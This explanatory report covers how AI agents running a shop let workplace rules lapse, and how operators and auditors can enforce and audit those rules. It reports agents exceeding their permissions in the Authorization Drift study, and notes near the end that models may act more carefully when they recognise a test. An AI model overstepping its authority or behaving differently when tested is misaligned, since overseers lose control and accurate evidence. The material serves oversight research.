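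Regular enforcement can also fail if the penalty is too mild. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes day-care centers in Israel that introduced a small fine for late pickups. Late pickups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra time, and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. If an agent announces a trivial penalty or drops a serious one, restoring the old rule may not bring back the old behavior.

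None of these studies involved an AI manager, and the penalties they examined, such as a night in jail, differ from a written warning. Together, the studies support steady enforcement over rare, severe penalties, as long as the penalty matters to the person who faces it.

### The cost of three responses

Suppose an operator discovers that its agent has let an employee come late for months. A union contract with a just-cause clause covers the shop. All the dollar amounts and working hours in this example are invented:

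- The employee works four shifts a week, is late to three, and earns $500 a week.
- Each late arrival costs the shop $60 in sales.
- A replacement costs $1,500 to hire and is always punctual.
- Arbitration takes 26 weeks and costs the operator $6,000.
- A fresh notice to all staff, with proper records afterward, costs $500.
- A dismissed employee finds no other work during the 26 weeks.

The employee gets a written warning at the third late arrival after a new notice and a final warning at the sixth, and is dismissed at the ninth. At the current rate, the ninth would come three weeks after the notice.

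| Response and outcome over 26 weeks | Cost to operator | Pay the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tolerating the lateness | $4,680 | $0 |
| Dismiss at once; arbitrator orders full back pay | $20,500 | $0, after a 26-week wait |
| Dismiss at once; arbitrator reinstates without back pay | $7,500 | $13,000 |
| Give notice; employee improves after the first warning | $680 | $0 |
| Give notice, then dismiss; union accepts it | $2,540 | $11,500 |
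| Give notice, then dismiss; operator wins in arbitration | $8,540 | $11,500 |

The overturned crackdown is expensive because the shop pays twice for the same shifts, once to the replacement and once in back pay. The shop won't always lose that much. If outcomes follow the split in Dell'Omo and Jones's 88 lax-enforcement awards, and workers whose penalties are reduced get half their back pay on average, an immediate dismissal costs about $15,100. That estimate is rough, because published awards aren't a random sample and many disputes settle before an award.

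Tolerating the lateness costs the operator less than an immediate dismissal, which may be one reason managers overlook lateness. Renewed notice costs less than either unless the dispute goes to arbitration. Even then, it costs less than half as much as the overturned crackdown, although the operator would need about 47 weeks of avoided lateness to recover the money.

Without a union contract, an operator that employs people at will can dismiss the employee immediately and pay only the $1,500 for a replacement, while the employee loses $13,000 in wages. The operator then has little financial reason to prevent its agent's lapses, or to warn people before it starts punishing them for what the agent allowed.

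## How can an agent keep its rules and still make exceptions?

An agent can avoid lapses without applying every rule in every case. In June 2026, two psychiatrists from a Boston hospital tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. According to The Next Web, the employee on duty could not take cash, a card or a payment app because nobody had authorized staff to accept payments. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email. An employee should usually respect the limits of their authority, but here nobody in the shop had the power to make an obvious exception.

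### Rules and judgment

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) separates the two by timing, since lawmakers decide in advance what violates a rule, while a judge decides afterward what violates a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so Kaplow concluded that they are worth writing where the same situation comes up often. Luna's handbook happened to fit this advice. It set a fixed threshold for lateness, which is common, and left room for discretion over dismissal, which is rare and depends on the whole record.

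The argument that rules save time is weaker for an agent, which can read an employee's entire file in seconds. But rules also protect people who don't ask for favors, and they let employees know where they stand. An employee who knows that the third late arrival brings a warning doesn't have to guess what a manager means by "reasonable punctuality."

Rules also help a decision-maker resist pressure. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) that judges find it easier to make an unpopular decision if they can rely on a firm, clear principle. He added that a judge who announces a general rule constrains their own later decisions. An agent that writes a policy gets this benefit only if the policy is in its context when the next case comes up.

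The main argument for judgment is that the wording of a rule never matches its purpose exactly. Frederick Schauer's example in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy diners. The ban also keeps out quiet dogs, and it does nothing about other nuisances. Aristotle thought a judge should correct the law in such cases by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts.

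Mercy is a separate reason to depart from a rule. An employee may have no excuse for being late, but a manager may let it go because the employee is having a terrible month. Sometimes the rule itself is bad, and applying it consistently spreads the harm. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have violated California labor law. Making that schedule a policy for all staff would have made things worse.

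Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says rules can make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, but can't anticipate every situation. It favors firm rules where mistakes would have very serious consequences, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganized in October 2026, is based on faithfulness to human intent. It says that, within firm boundaries, models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, and use judgment where the instructions don't cover a situation.

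Anthropic's criteria support firmer rules in a shop than one might expect given the small sums at stake. Claudius's customers showed that flexible prices encourage manipulation, and Luna's handling of lateness showed that its judgment alone was not reliable enough. It is probably best to fix when an agent has to make a decision and leave it some freedom over what it decides.

### A register that a program can read

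An operator can make that division with a rule register, a database of all the rules in force, stored outside the agent's context window. Each entry must make sense to a reader, as a handbook rule does, but it must also be precise enough for an ordinary program to detect when the rule applies, so the author has to settle questions that Luna's handbook left open.

The entry below shows Luna's attendance rule in this form. The text follows the terms that The Star reported, and the other details are invented.

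| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days bring a formal written warning; repeated lateness can lead to termination |
| Trigger | The third unexcused late arrival within 30 days, counting only those since the last warning; "late" means more than five minutes after the scheduled start |
| Data source | Sign-in times at the till, compared with the rota |
| Action | A written warning to the employee, with a copy to the operator |
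| Deadline | Two days after the third late arrival |
| Person responsible | A named manager at the operator |
| Version | 1, in force from April 10, 2026 |
| Review date | July 10, 2026 |

The data source matters as much as the wording. If the program counted entries in Luna's own log, it would miss the 11 late arrivals that Luna never recorded. A count based on sign-in times doesn't depend on Luna noticing each late arrival.

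The agent should be able to read the register and propose entries, but not edit rules in force. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that agent governance should not have to start over whenever the software that runs an agent changes, and proposes a common format with an adapter for each system. If Andon Labs did switch Luna from one model to another, an external register would have preserved both the rule and the count.

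Every evening, a scheduled program compares the day's sign-in times with the rota. It counts each employee's unexcused late arrivals over the last 30 days, including that day, but leaves out any before the employee's last warning. If there are at least three, it opens a case and puts the rule, the dates, any excuses and earlier exceptions into the agent's context window, so the agent doesn't have to remember that the rule exists.

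A reminder alone isn't enough. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the agent sometimes broke its instruction right after a reminder. The case therefore has to stay open until the agent takes the prescribed action or records an exception. If neither happens by the deadline, the program sends the case to the responsible manager.

In *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, Goryachev (2026) suggests a simpler check, which is a regular report of every policy the agent has not enforced in a given period. He writes that this report would have revealed the 17 late arrivals in a single line. It would have flagged the attendance policy, but with an incomplete count, because Luna's log was incomplete. It would also flag rules that nobody had broken, such as a ban on theft in a shop where nobody steals. A program that first looks for events that trigger a rule avoids both problems. Goryachev also proposes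 naming a human reviewer for each kind of decision about staff, which fits well with the register.

### The third late arrival

Suppose an employee is due at 11 a.m. and comes late on May 5, May 8 and May 16.

1. On the evening of May 5, the program finds a sign-in at 11:12, logs a late arrival and asks the employee for a reason. It does the same on May 8, after a sign-in at 11:09. The employee gives no reason for either day. The rule prescribes no action yet, so the program doesn't open a case.
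2. On May 16, the employee signs in at 11:25 and writes that the bus broke down. The program counts three late arrivals between April 17 and May 16, opens a case and sets a deadline of May 18.
3. Luna decides whether the breakdown excuses the delay. If it does, Luna records the reason, the count returns to two, and the program closes the case.
4. If it doesn't, Luna either sends the written warning or records an exception. The program confirms that the warning went out and starts a new count.
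5. If Luna has done none of this by the end of May 18, the manager at Andon Labs receives the case.

If Luna accepted the excuse, it would be following its rule, which covers only unexcused lateness. It would be making an exception only if it rejected the excuse and still decided not to send the warning. Recording the two separately matters because an agent that accepts every excuse can appear to follow its rule perfectly.

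The program also has to allow for its own mistakes. If the employee forgot to sign in, it should record the arrival time as unknown and ask someone, rather than assume the employee was late. Because the program runs separately from Luna, the case would still reach a human if Luna were offline, as it was when the psychiatrists visited.

With this process, the real employee would have received a warning soon after the third unexcused late arrival, or someone at Andon Labs would have learned that Luna had not sent one. Either way, the company would have known about the problem within days rather than months.

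### What an exception has to record

Before an agent makes an exception, it should record the rule and its version, the reason for the exception, who approved it, when the exception ends, and who else would qualify. Recording who else would qualify helps test whether the exception is fair. If the agent can't describe other people who should get the same treatment, the real reason may be that this person asked more persistently.

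The agent also has to verify any approval that someone claims to have. Anthropic's constitution says that if another agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved it. The record should therefore name the person who had the authority and link to their message. If the reason for an exception is medical, colleagues who can see the record need to know only that the employee had an accepted reason.

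Employees should also be able to ask in advance, so someone with a dental appointment on Tuesday can find out on Monday whether a late start will count against them. The program applies the recorded answer even if the agent no longer has access to the conversation on Tuesday.

An agent that keeps records can still be too generous, because a language model can supply a plausible reason for almost anything. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to TechFeed. One remedy is to limit leniency, for example by letting each employee have one warning waived per year without giving a reason. Quiet employees then get as much leniency as persuasive ones. Some employees will feel entitled to the waiver and make sure to use it, but at least the operator knows in advance the maximum number of warnings that will be waived.

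If the agent makes three exceptions to a rule for the same reason, the register should move the rule's review date forward, because the rule may be wrong for those cases. If nobody reviews it, staff may also come to see the exceptions as normal practice.

### Reviving, amending or repealing a lapsed rule

When Luna found its handbook again, it proposed a penalty in the same exchange. A register can prevent this by suspending penalties under a neglected rule until someone decides what to do with the rule. The program keeps logging events in the meantime.

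A short delay doesn't require the full procedure. If the agent discovers after three days that it forgot a warning, it can send the warning late and explain the delay. But after, say, two missed actions or 14 days past a deadline, staff may reasonably think the rule no longer applies. The agent then needs to give fresh notice before enforcing it, for the reasons arbitrators give in cases of lax enforcement.

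The manager responsible must first find out why the rule lapsed. If the data source failed or the agent ignored cases the rule covered, the operator may be able to restore the rule unchanged after fixing the fault. If the agent kept making exceptions for similar reasons, the operator should probably amend the rule. For example, if nobody minded that staff came ten minutes late on quiet weekdays, the rule could allow that. If the lapse caused no harm at all, the rule may be unnecessary.

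The agent can draft a rule change, but a human should approve it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns against letting a system relax its own limits after a violation, because people could provoke violations in order to loosen them. Claudius's customers would soon have learned to do this. A human should also approve stricter rules, because an agent that has just discovered a lapse may overreact in ways that hurt staff.

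The operator then notifies everyone affected and, if it is reviving a rule, sets aside earlier violations. The notice should name someone who can answer questions. It should also appear wherever customers see the terms, and those who have already bought something should keep the terms they bought under. Even a repeal needs notice, because otherwise conscientious employees will keep following a rule that their better-informed colleagues ignore.

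The register stores the amended rule as a new version and keeps the old one, so the agent can judge each event under the version in force at the time. The operator should also remove the old text from the agent's notes and summaries. The results of *PM-Bench* suggest that an agent with both versions in its memory may well apply the wrong one.

### Turning written instructions into checks

Part of this design already exists for coding agents. Developers write instructions for these agents in files with names like AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 public code repositories contain such files. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that turns these instructions into small programs that check whether the agent follows them.

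ContextCov first splits the file into single instructions and has a language model rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about testing the backend, not the whole project. Models then write the checks, which developers can read and edit. Some checks intercept the agent's commands and block forbidden ones, with a message naming the rule. Others inspect the agent's code. If a rule requires judgment, a language model reviews the work but can only issue a warning.

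Sharma tested the system on 300 software repair tasks from 12 repositories. A GPT-5.2 agent received either the instruction file alone, the file plus feedback from a critic (Claude Opus 4.5), or the file plus ContextCov's checks. With either kind of feedback, the agent could correct its work up to five times.

| Setup | Final work free of violations | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
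| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Feedback from a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Feedback from executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The compliance scores are biased toward ContextCov because the checks that corrected its agent also graded the results. The critic's score is also doubtful. Sharma reports 151 clean results out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations for that group, whether the checks or the critic did the grading. Two such different graders are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be an error. These scores are not enough to conclude that a critic makes an agent less compliant.

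The share of tasks solved is better evidence, because the benchmark's own tests determine it. With ContextCov, the agent solved 13 more tasks than with the instruction file alone (p = 0.031). The gain is modest, but it suggests that strict checks don't have to make an agent worse at solving tasks.

The checks were also sometimes wrong. Human reviewers examined 384 of the violations that ContextCov had flagged in existing code and agreed with 82.8%, so about one alarm in six was false. A false alarm wastes a little of a coding agent's time, but an unjustified warning can stay in an employee's file for years. Counting late arrivals should be more accurate than checking coding style, but a program should still open a case for a person to decide instead of sending the warning itself.

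Most of ContextCov's checks look for forbidden actions, while Luna's fault was failing to act. An operator can sometimes catch this kind of failure by making an overdue duty block a later action. For example, the instructions for Microsoft's code editor VS Code require an agent to check for compilation errors before it runs any script. Similarly, an operator could stop an agent from publishing next week's rota while an attendance case is overdue. The agent has to publish the rota anyway, so it can't overlook the case for long.

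### Runtime contracts

Runtime contracts apply the same idea to a wider range of agents. They specify what an agent may do, in a form that software can enforce while the agent works. The best-known proposal, Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts (2026), has four parts: preconditions that must hold before an action, invariants that must always hold, governance policies, and procedures for recovering from a violation.

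A contract for Luna could require a written warning under a rule in force before any dismissal (a precondition) and bar anyone from working seven days in a row (an invariant). It could also require Luna to send Andon Labs a copy of every warning (a governance policy) and to give all staff fresh notice after a long lapse (a recovery procedure). According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Bhardwaj's contracts offer probabilistic guarantees of compliance and a mathematical bound on drift. But the paper argues that contracts with individual agents are no longer enough for accountability once a group of humans and agents passes a certain threshold.

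*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes attaching the policy's version to each decision. Software checks every action the agent proposes against the current version and allows it, denies it or sends it for review. After any retry, change of model or change of policy, the software checks again whether the model may do the task. In a shop, it could allow a written warning, deny a dismissal with no earlier warning, and send any other dismissal for review. The paper describes the minimum that such a policy should contain, not a working system.

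A contract for Luna's rule would also have to account for earlier events, because the third late arrival looks just like the first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. It too presents no implementation or experiments, so ContextCov's results remain the stronger evidence that software enforcement can work.

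Checking proposed actions would not have caught Luna's missing warning, because Luna never proposed one. Contracts detect violations of declared rules but may also miss drift that no rule covers, as Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*. When Luna told the employee not to worry too much about being late, it weakened the attendance rule without violating it. An operator could add a rule that the agent must not promise leniency without recording an exception. But a program can't easily recognize such a promise, so a language model would have to read the messages and flag doubtful ones for a human.

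### Rigid enforcement and too many rules

Software that enforces a rule will apply it even where everyone involved would agree to make an exception. ContextCov is strict by design. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", which names one tool for installing software packages, it blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma defends this strictness by arguing that developers can correct a mistaken block, while unnoticed violations accumulate. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* similarly argues that a human can reverse a mistaken block, but the harm from an action that should have been blocked may be permanent.

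This argument supports being strict with the agent, not with the people it manages. When in doubt, the agent should withhold a penalty. Delaying a dismissal until a human has reviewed it protects the employee, while issuing a warning whenever the records are unclear penalizes the employee for the uncertainty.

Automating only the parts of a rule that suit automation also helps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test by Koch (2026) for identifying those parts. Koch reserves automatic controls for urgent matters that software can observe and that have a definite answer, and leaves the rest to measures such as written policy, escalation to humans and later audits. Counting late arrivals passes this test, but deciding whether a broken-down bus is a good excuse doesn't, because reasonable managers could disagree.

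Some rigidity will remain because, once a program has opened a case and prepared a warning, sending it is the easiest response. A busy manager or an agreeable agent may send it without considering the alternatives. Showing earlier exceptions next to the rule may help, but only if someone reads them.

Another objection is that agents write too many rules. A human manager has to find time to draft a policy, while an agent can write one in seconds after every small problem. Sharma's 12 instruction files averaged only 125 lines, yet ContextCov turned them into 788 checks, or about 66 per repository. If each of 66 checks raised one false alarm a month, the manager would get about two a day and might soon stop reading them. ContextCov did worst in the repository with the most checks, 135, where the agent solved none of the six tasks, compared with three when it had only the instruction file. Six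 tasks are too few to show that the number of checks was the cause, but the result is a reason for caution.

Unenforced rules also create expectations. If an agent promises staff a written warning before any dismissal and nobody checks that it keeps the promise, the operator may be worse off than if the agent had promised nothing.

An operator can limit the number of rules by refusing to register any that lack a trigger, a data source or a deadline. Advice such as "Be friendly to customers" can stay in the handbook. The operator can also set a maximum, for example 20 rules, so that the agent has to propose dropping one before it adds another. Every rule should expire on its review date unless the operator renews it. Staff should be told before a rule expires, because an unannounced expiry would mislead them as much as the agent forgetting the rule.

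Kaplow's point about frequency suggests that an agent should decide an unusual case on its merits, record the reasons, and write a rule only if similar cases keep coming up. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor. A policy on toilet bowl covers would probably never apply again, but a rule requiring approval for unusually large orders might prevent similar mistakes.

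## How can an auditor detect that an agent's rules have drifted?

An auditor can detect rule drift by comparing what a rule required with what the agent did, using records that the agent doesn't control. Reading the rule isn't enough, because its text stays the same when its application drifts. If the operator keeps a rule register, much of the evidence is already there. Otherwise the auditor has to reconstruct it in seven steps:

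1. Recover every version of the rule.
2. List the triggering events from records that the agent doesn't keep, such as a time clock.
3. Match each event to what the agent did about it.
4. Sort the departures into lapses, exceptions and amendments.
5. Test for change over time and for differences between people.
6. Replay past cases on a copy of the agent.
7. Ask a copy of the agent to state the rule unaided.

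The auditor should collect the evidence before questioning the live agent, because any question about a rule may put that rule back into the context window. When people at Andon Labs asked Luna to search for its guidelines, they learned that the handbook still existed, but they also reminded Luna of it, so nobody could observe how long Luna would otherwise have gone without it.

### Reconstructing the rule and the events

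A rule's wording may differ between the handbook file, the message that announced it to staff, and the agent's notes and summaries, which may shorten it. The auditor needs all of these versions, with dates. The file is the right standard for judging the agent, but the announcement matters more in determining what employees had reason to expect.

The auditor also has to settle any ambiguity in the rule before looking at the results. Luna's 17 late arrivals amount to five triggering events if the count restarts after every third one, and to 15 if it doesn't. If Luna issued no warnings unprompted, zero in five events would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an agent that issues them up to 45% of the time. Zero in 15 would lower that limit to 18%. An auditor who chose the count afterward could therefore make the evidence look stronger or weaker. The 18% limit is also too low, because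 the 15 events overlap and one missing handbook probably explains them all.

The list of events should come from a source such as a time clock, the first login at the till or the shop's alarm system. An auditor would also need a copy of each day's rota as it stood that morning, because Luna made the staff schedules. If an agent later moves the start of a shift from 11:00 to 11:30, a late arrival can look on time even though nobody edited the attendance log.

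An audit can miss many events without outside records. Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals (35%). An auditor who read only the log would have missed the other 11 and found two triggering events instead of five, with the count restarting after each one.

With so few events, the rate is only a rough guide to how reliably Luna logs lateness in general. Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 59%. The formula assumes that Luna was equally likely to log each late arrival, independently of the others. If Luna stopped checking the time for two weeks, that assumption fails and the real uncertainty is greater.

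Outside records have gaps too, but an auditor can estimate their size by comparing two records. Suppose the time clock recorded 15 late arrivals and the alarm system recorded 12, with 10 in both. The clock recorded 10 of the alarm system's 12, or five in six. If it recorded the same share of all late arrivals, there were about 18 in total. The two records together list 17, so about one is missing from both. The estimate is too low if both systems tend to fail on the same days, for example during power cuts.

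The operator can make later audits much easier by saving what was in the agent's context window at the start of each session. Hafez and colleagues point out that detecting a dropped or altered message takes two records, one of what was sent and one of what arrived. For a handbook, these would be the stored file and the saved windows. A program could then search the windows for the rule and report, for example, that it was missing from all of them between May 4 and July 10. This can reveal a problem before anyone comes late. But a summary may reword the rule, so a text search would sometimes raise a false alarm.

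### Matching and sorting

For every triggering event, the auditor records whether the agent took the prescribed action on time, late, in the wrong form (such as a friendly reminder instead of a written warning) or not at all. Actions that followed a prompt from the operator need a separate column, because they are weak evidence of whether the agent keeps its rules on its own. The Next Web listed this first among the open questions about Luna, noting that every important decision had so far followed a human prompt.

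The auditor should also look for warnings without a triggering event, because an agent that warned everyone every week would have a perfect enforcement rate.

When sorting the remaining departures into lapses and exceptions, the auditor should accept only reasons that the agent recorded when it acted, not explanations it gives months later. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries". The reply shows that Luna had noticed the lateness, but Luna cited no rule or reason, so the event still counts as a lapse. If the agent announced an amendment, the auditor judges later events under the amended rule, which some of them may no longer trigger.

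An auditor should report two rates. The enforcement rate is the share of triggering events after which the agent took the prescribed action. The compliance rate also counts events for which the agent recorded an exception. If an agent took the prescribed action after 13 of 20 events, recorded exceptions for three and let four lapse, its enforcement rate is 65% and its compliance rate is 80%. If enforcement falls while compliance stays high, the agent is making more exceptions on purpose, and the operator should look at its reasons. If both fall, the agent is probably losing track of the rule.

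Leniency can also move to decisions that neither rate covers. The Hustle reports that Luna granted days off even when the store had to close as a result. An employee who used to come late could ask for the day off instead, and the attendance figures would improve even though the store was closed. An auditor can catch this by tracking a total that includes the effects of both lateness and days off, such as the number of advertised opening hours the store was closed.

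### How many lapses amount to drift

Even a fairly reliable agent lapses occasionally, so one lapse is weak evidence of drift. The table gives the chances of lapses over 14 triggering events, assuming the events are independent.

| True compliance | At least one lapse | Three or more lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 3% |
| 90% | 77% | 16% |
| 80% | 96% | 55% |

If an agent complies with a rule 80% of the time, an auditor must check at least 14 events to have a 95% chance of seeing a lapse (1 − 0.8^14 = 0.956). Fourteen events is therefore a reasonable sample for finding out whether an agent ever lapses. But an agent with 95% compliance also has about an even chance of at least one lapse in 14 events, so a single lapse hardly distinguishes the two agents. Three lapses distinguish them much better, but an auditor who waited for three would miss the 80% agent 45% of the time.

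A sample with no lapses can also mislead. After 14 events without a lapse, true compliance could still be as low as 81%. It takes 59 events in a row without a lapse to conclude with 95% confidence that compliance is at least 95%. An agent that handles refunds could reach 59 events in a morning, but a shop with three employees may not issue that many written warnings in a decade.

Statistics are of little use for rare events, so the auditor does better to examine each case. One missed warning, together with saved context windows that lack the handbook, is stronger evidence of a lasting fault than three unexplained missed warnings.

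### Detecting a change over time

An agent that followed a rule 90% of the time over a year may have lapsed occasionally throughout, or it may have followed the rule until late November and then stopped. Only the second pattern is drift. Factories have long used control charts to tell the two apart. A basic chart plots the number of faults in each period and marks a limit that ordinary variation should rarely exceed, usually three standard deviations above the average.

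An agent with 95% compliance and 14 triggering events a month averages 0.7 lapses a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A control chart with its limit three standard deviations above that average, at roughly 3.1, raises an alarm at four lapses in a month. A false alarm would occur about once in 20 years. If compliance fell to 80%, the chart would have only a 30% chance of detecting the drop in any given month, and detection would take about 46 triggering events on average.

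A cumulative-sum test detects small changes sooner because it accumulates evidence across events. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each lapse adds 8 points, and each event without a lapse subtracts 1, though the score never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 16.

The points come from comparing two possibilities, that compliance is still 95% or that it has fallen to 80%. A lapse is four times as likely if compliance has fallen (0.20 / 0.05), while an event without a lapse is 0.84 times as likely (0.80 / 0.95). The logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and −0.17, a ratio of about 8 to −1.

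In this invented example, an agent keeps its refund rule for five events and then begins to slip:

| Event | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Rule followed each time | 0 |
| 6 | Lapse | 8 |
| 7 to 9 | Rule followed each time | 7, 6, 5 |
| 10 | Lapse | 13 |
| 11 | Rule followed | 12 |
| 12 | Lapse | 20 (alarm) |

If no other lapse had followed the one at event 6, its effect on the score would have faded after eight more events. With these settings, the test gives a false alarm about once every 220 events while compliance is 95%, and it takes about 17 events on average to detect a fall to 80%. It is faster than the monthly chart partly because it allows more false alarms. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but detection will then take longer.

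If an agent stops applying a rule altogether, the score reaches 16 at the second missed action. If someone had run this test on Luna from the start, counting late arrivals afresh after every third one, the alarm would have come at the employee's sixth late arrival. Given how often this employee was late, that was probably around the eighth of the 23 shifts. A partial decline takes much longer to detect, because 17 triggering events at two a month would take more than eight months.

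The auditor should first list the changes whose dates are known, such as a new model, a revised prompt or different software for summaries, and then compare the agent's compliance before and after each. Trying every possible date and keeping the one with the largest difference is much less reliable, because random variation alone will nearly always make some date look like a turning point.

### Comparing people

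An agent can treat people differently even while its overall compliance holds steady. The auditor should calculate the rates for each employee, or for groups of customers, and compare those in similar situations, as arbitrators do. The auditor should also compare recording rates, because uneven logging leads to uneven warnings.

Small samples are again a problem. Suppose one employee received a warning after five of six triggering events and a colleague after only one of six. If the six warnings had fallen at random among the 12 events, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. With ten times as many events and the same proportions, chance would be practically ruled out.

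Comparing many people creates false leads. Ten employees form 45 pairs, and even if the agent treated everyone alike, a test that wrongly flags 5% of pairs would flag about two. A flagged pair is therefore a reason to read both files, and perhaps to run both cases again with the names swapped.

### Replaying past cases

A replay puts a copy of the agent back into an earlier situation and records what it does. The auditor restores the context window and memory files from that day, uses the same version of the model, and disconnects the tools that send real messages or money. The files must not include anything that happened later, or the copy may find a note about the dismissal and act on it.

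For each case, the auditor needs to run a copy of the agent repeatedly with the original context and repeatedly with the rule added. If the copy misses the warning in the first set of runs but issues it in the second, the original agent probably lacked the rule or failed to look it up. If it misses the warning in both, something else is at fault, perhaps how it counts late arrivals or a habit it copied from its earlier replies. If it issues the warning in both, the original lapse may have been random, or the auditor may not have reconstructed the situation accurately.

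Twenty runs per set give a better estimate than three, though still an imprecise one. If the copy issues a warning in ten of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true warning rate is 30% to 70%. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always acts from one that rarely does.

The wording of the prompt can determine the result. Luna recommended dismissal only after what Scottish Legal News calls "further prompting". An auditor who asks whether an employee is still suitable has suggested an answer, and one who asks even a neutral question about the employee's attendance has revealed that attendance matters. In the fairest replay, the auditor asks nothing, gives the copy the same sign-in time, messages and deliveries that the original agent received that morning, and watches whether it acts on the lateness.

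### Asking for the rule

A recall test checks whether the agent can still state its rule and how much help it needs to do so. The auditor runs the test in stages, starting with the least help because each stage reveals something about the rule, and uses a fresh copy of the agent each time.

| What the copy receives | What a failure suggests | What Luna did, according to the reports |
|---|---|---|
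| An ordinary late arrival, with no question | The agent doesn't apply the rule unprompted | Issued no formal warning for weeks, in most accounts |
| An open question about its staff policies, without access to memory | The rule isn't in the context window | Not reported |
| The same question, with access to memory | The agent doesn't search, or searches badly | Found the handbook when told to search for it |
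| The text of the rule and the dates of the late arrivals | The agent can't apply the rule or doesn't want to | Proposed a warning |

People at Andon Labs gave Luna more help than the third stage allows by telling it to search and what to search for. It is unknown whether Luna would have searched after an open question. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs sees the problem as typical of current agents, which it believes follow direct instructions but struggle to retain knowledge for long and to act on their own initiative.

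An agent can pass the second stage and still fail the first, as GPT-4o's results in *TriggerBench* showed. It may also pass only the first. For example, an agent may be unable to recite its refund policy yet open the right file whenever a customer asks for a refund, which is good rule-keeping. The recall test can help explain a low compliance rate, but it can't replace measuring compliance.

The auditor can also ask the employees what the rule is. If the handbook allows no lateness but everyone in the shop says that being ten minutes late doesn't matter, the rule has drifted in practice, even if the agent can still recite it correctly.

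### Agents that behave differently when tested

A language model can sometimes tell that a situation is artificial and may then take more care than usual. The auditor can check for this by comparing replays with the live record. Suppose the agent issued a warning after 60% of real triggering events, but its copies do so in 95% of replays of the same events. The copies may have recognized the test, or the reconstructed context may contain something the agent lacked at the time. In either case, the replays overstate how well the agent keeps its rule, since the rate employees experienced was 60%.

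An audit can change the live agent's behavior. If the agent gets an email saying that a review of the attendance policy starts on Monday, the message may stay in its context or notes and act as a reminder for weeks. Auditors should keep their correspondence out of the agent's inbox and analyze the period after any reminder separately.

An operator can test a customer service agent by mixing a few invented refund requests with real ones, so that the agent is unlikely to recognize the test. This is riskier with staff discipline, because an invented late arrival could put a real warning in somebody's file. Those cases should be run on a copy of the agent that is disconnected from real staff records.

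### Authorization drift

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with "drift" in its title, examines agents that exceed their permissions during ordinary work, without anyone trying to trick them. This is a narrower problem than a rule that weakens over months. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact details, but the agent still searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

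The researchers distinguish four ways an agent can overstep: using unauthorized data, using unauthorized tools, working outside the task's scope, or working for longer than the task allows. They built 648 tasks in seven fields, such as finance and office work. Each has a permitted method that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. Software compares the agent's tool calls with a list of unauthorized ones, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

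The drift rate is the share of runs with at least one unauthorized call. Compliant success is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task without one. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, five of which appear here:

| Model | Task success | Drift rate | Compliant success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
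| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks had drift rates between 43% and 61%. Ministral-3-14B, a small model, had the highest compliant success of all 13. Llama-4-Maverick almost never overstepped, mainly because it got so little done. Putting a separate planning stage in front of some models had a similar effect. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but its success in runs without a violation dropped from 94% to 23%. An auditor who counts only forbidden actions would therefore give a nearly idle agent an excellent grade. Checking for compliance with Luna's rule would expose such an agent, because doing nothing after a third late arrival is itself a lapse.

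Drift also recurred across repeated runs of the same task. Over four rounds of runs, the overall rates varied by less than two percentage points from one round to the next. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an independent 57% chance of overstepping in every run, it would have overstepped at least once in about 97% of the tasks. It did so in 66%, so its violations were concentrated in certain tasks, where they recurred in most runs. An auditor therefore has good reason to replay many different cases, because running one case a hundred times measures that case precisely but may give a wrong impression of the rest.

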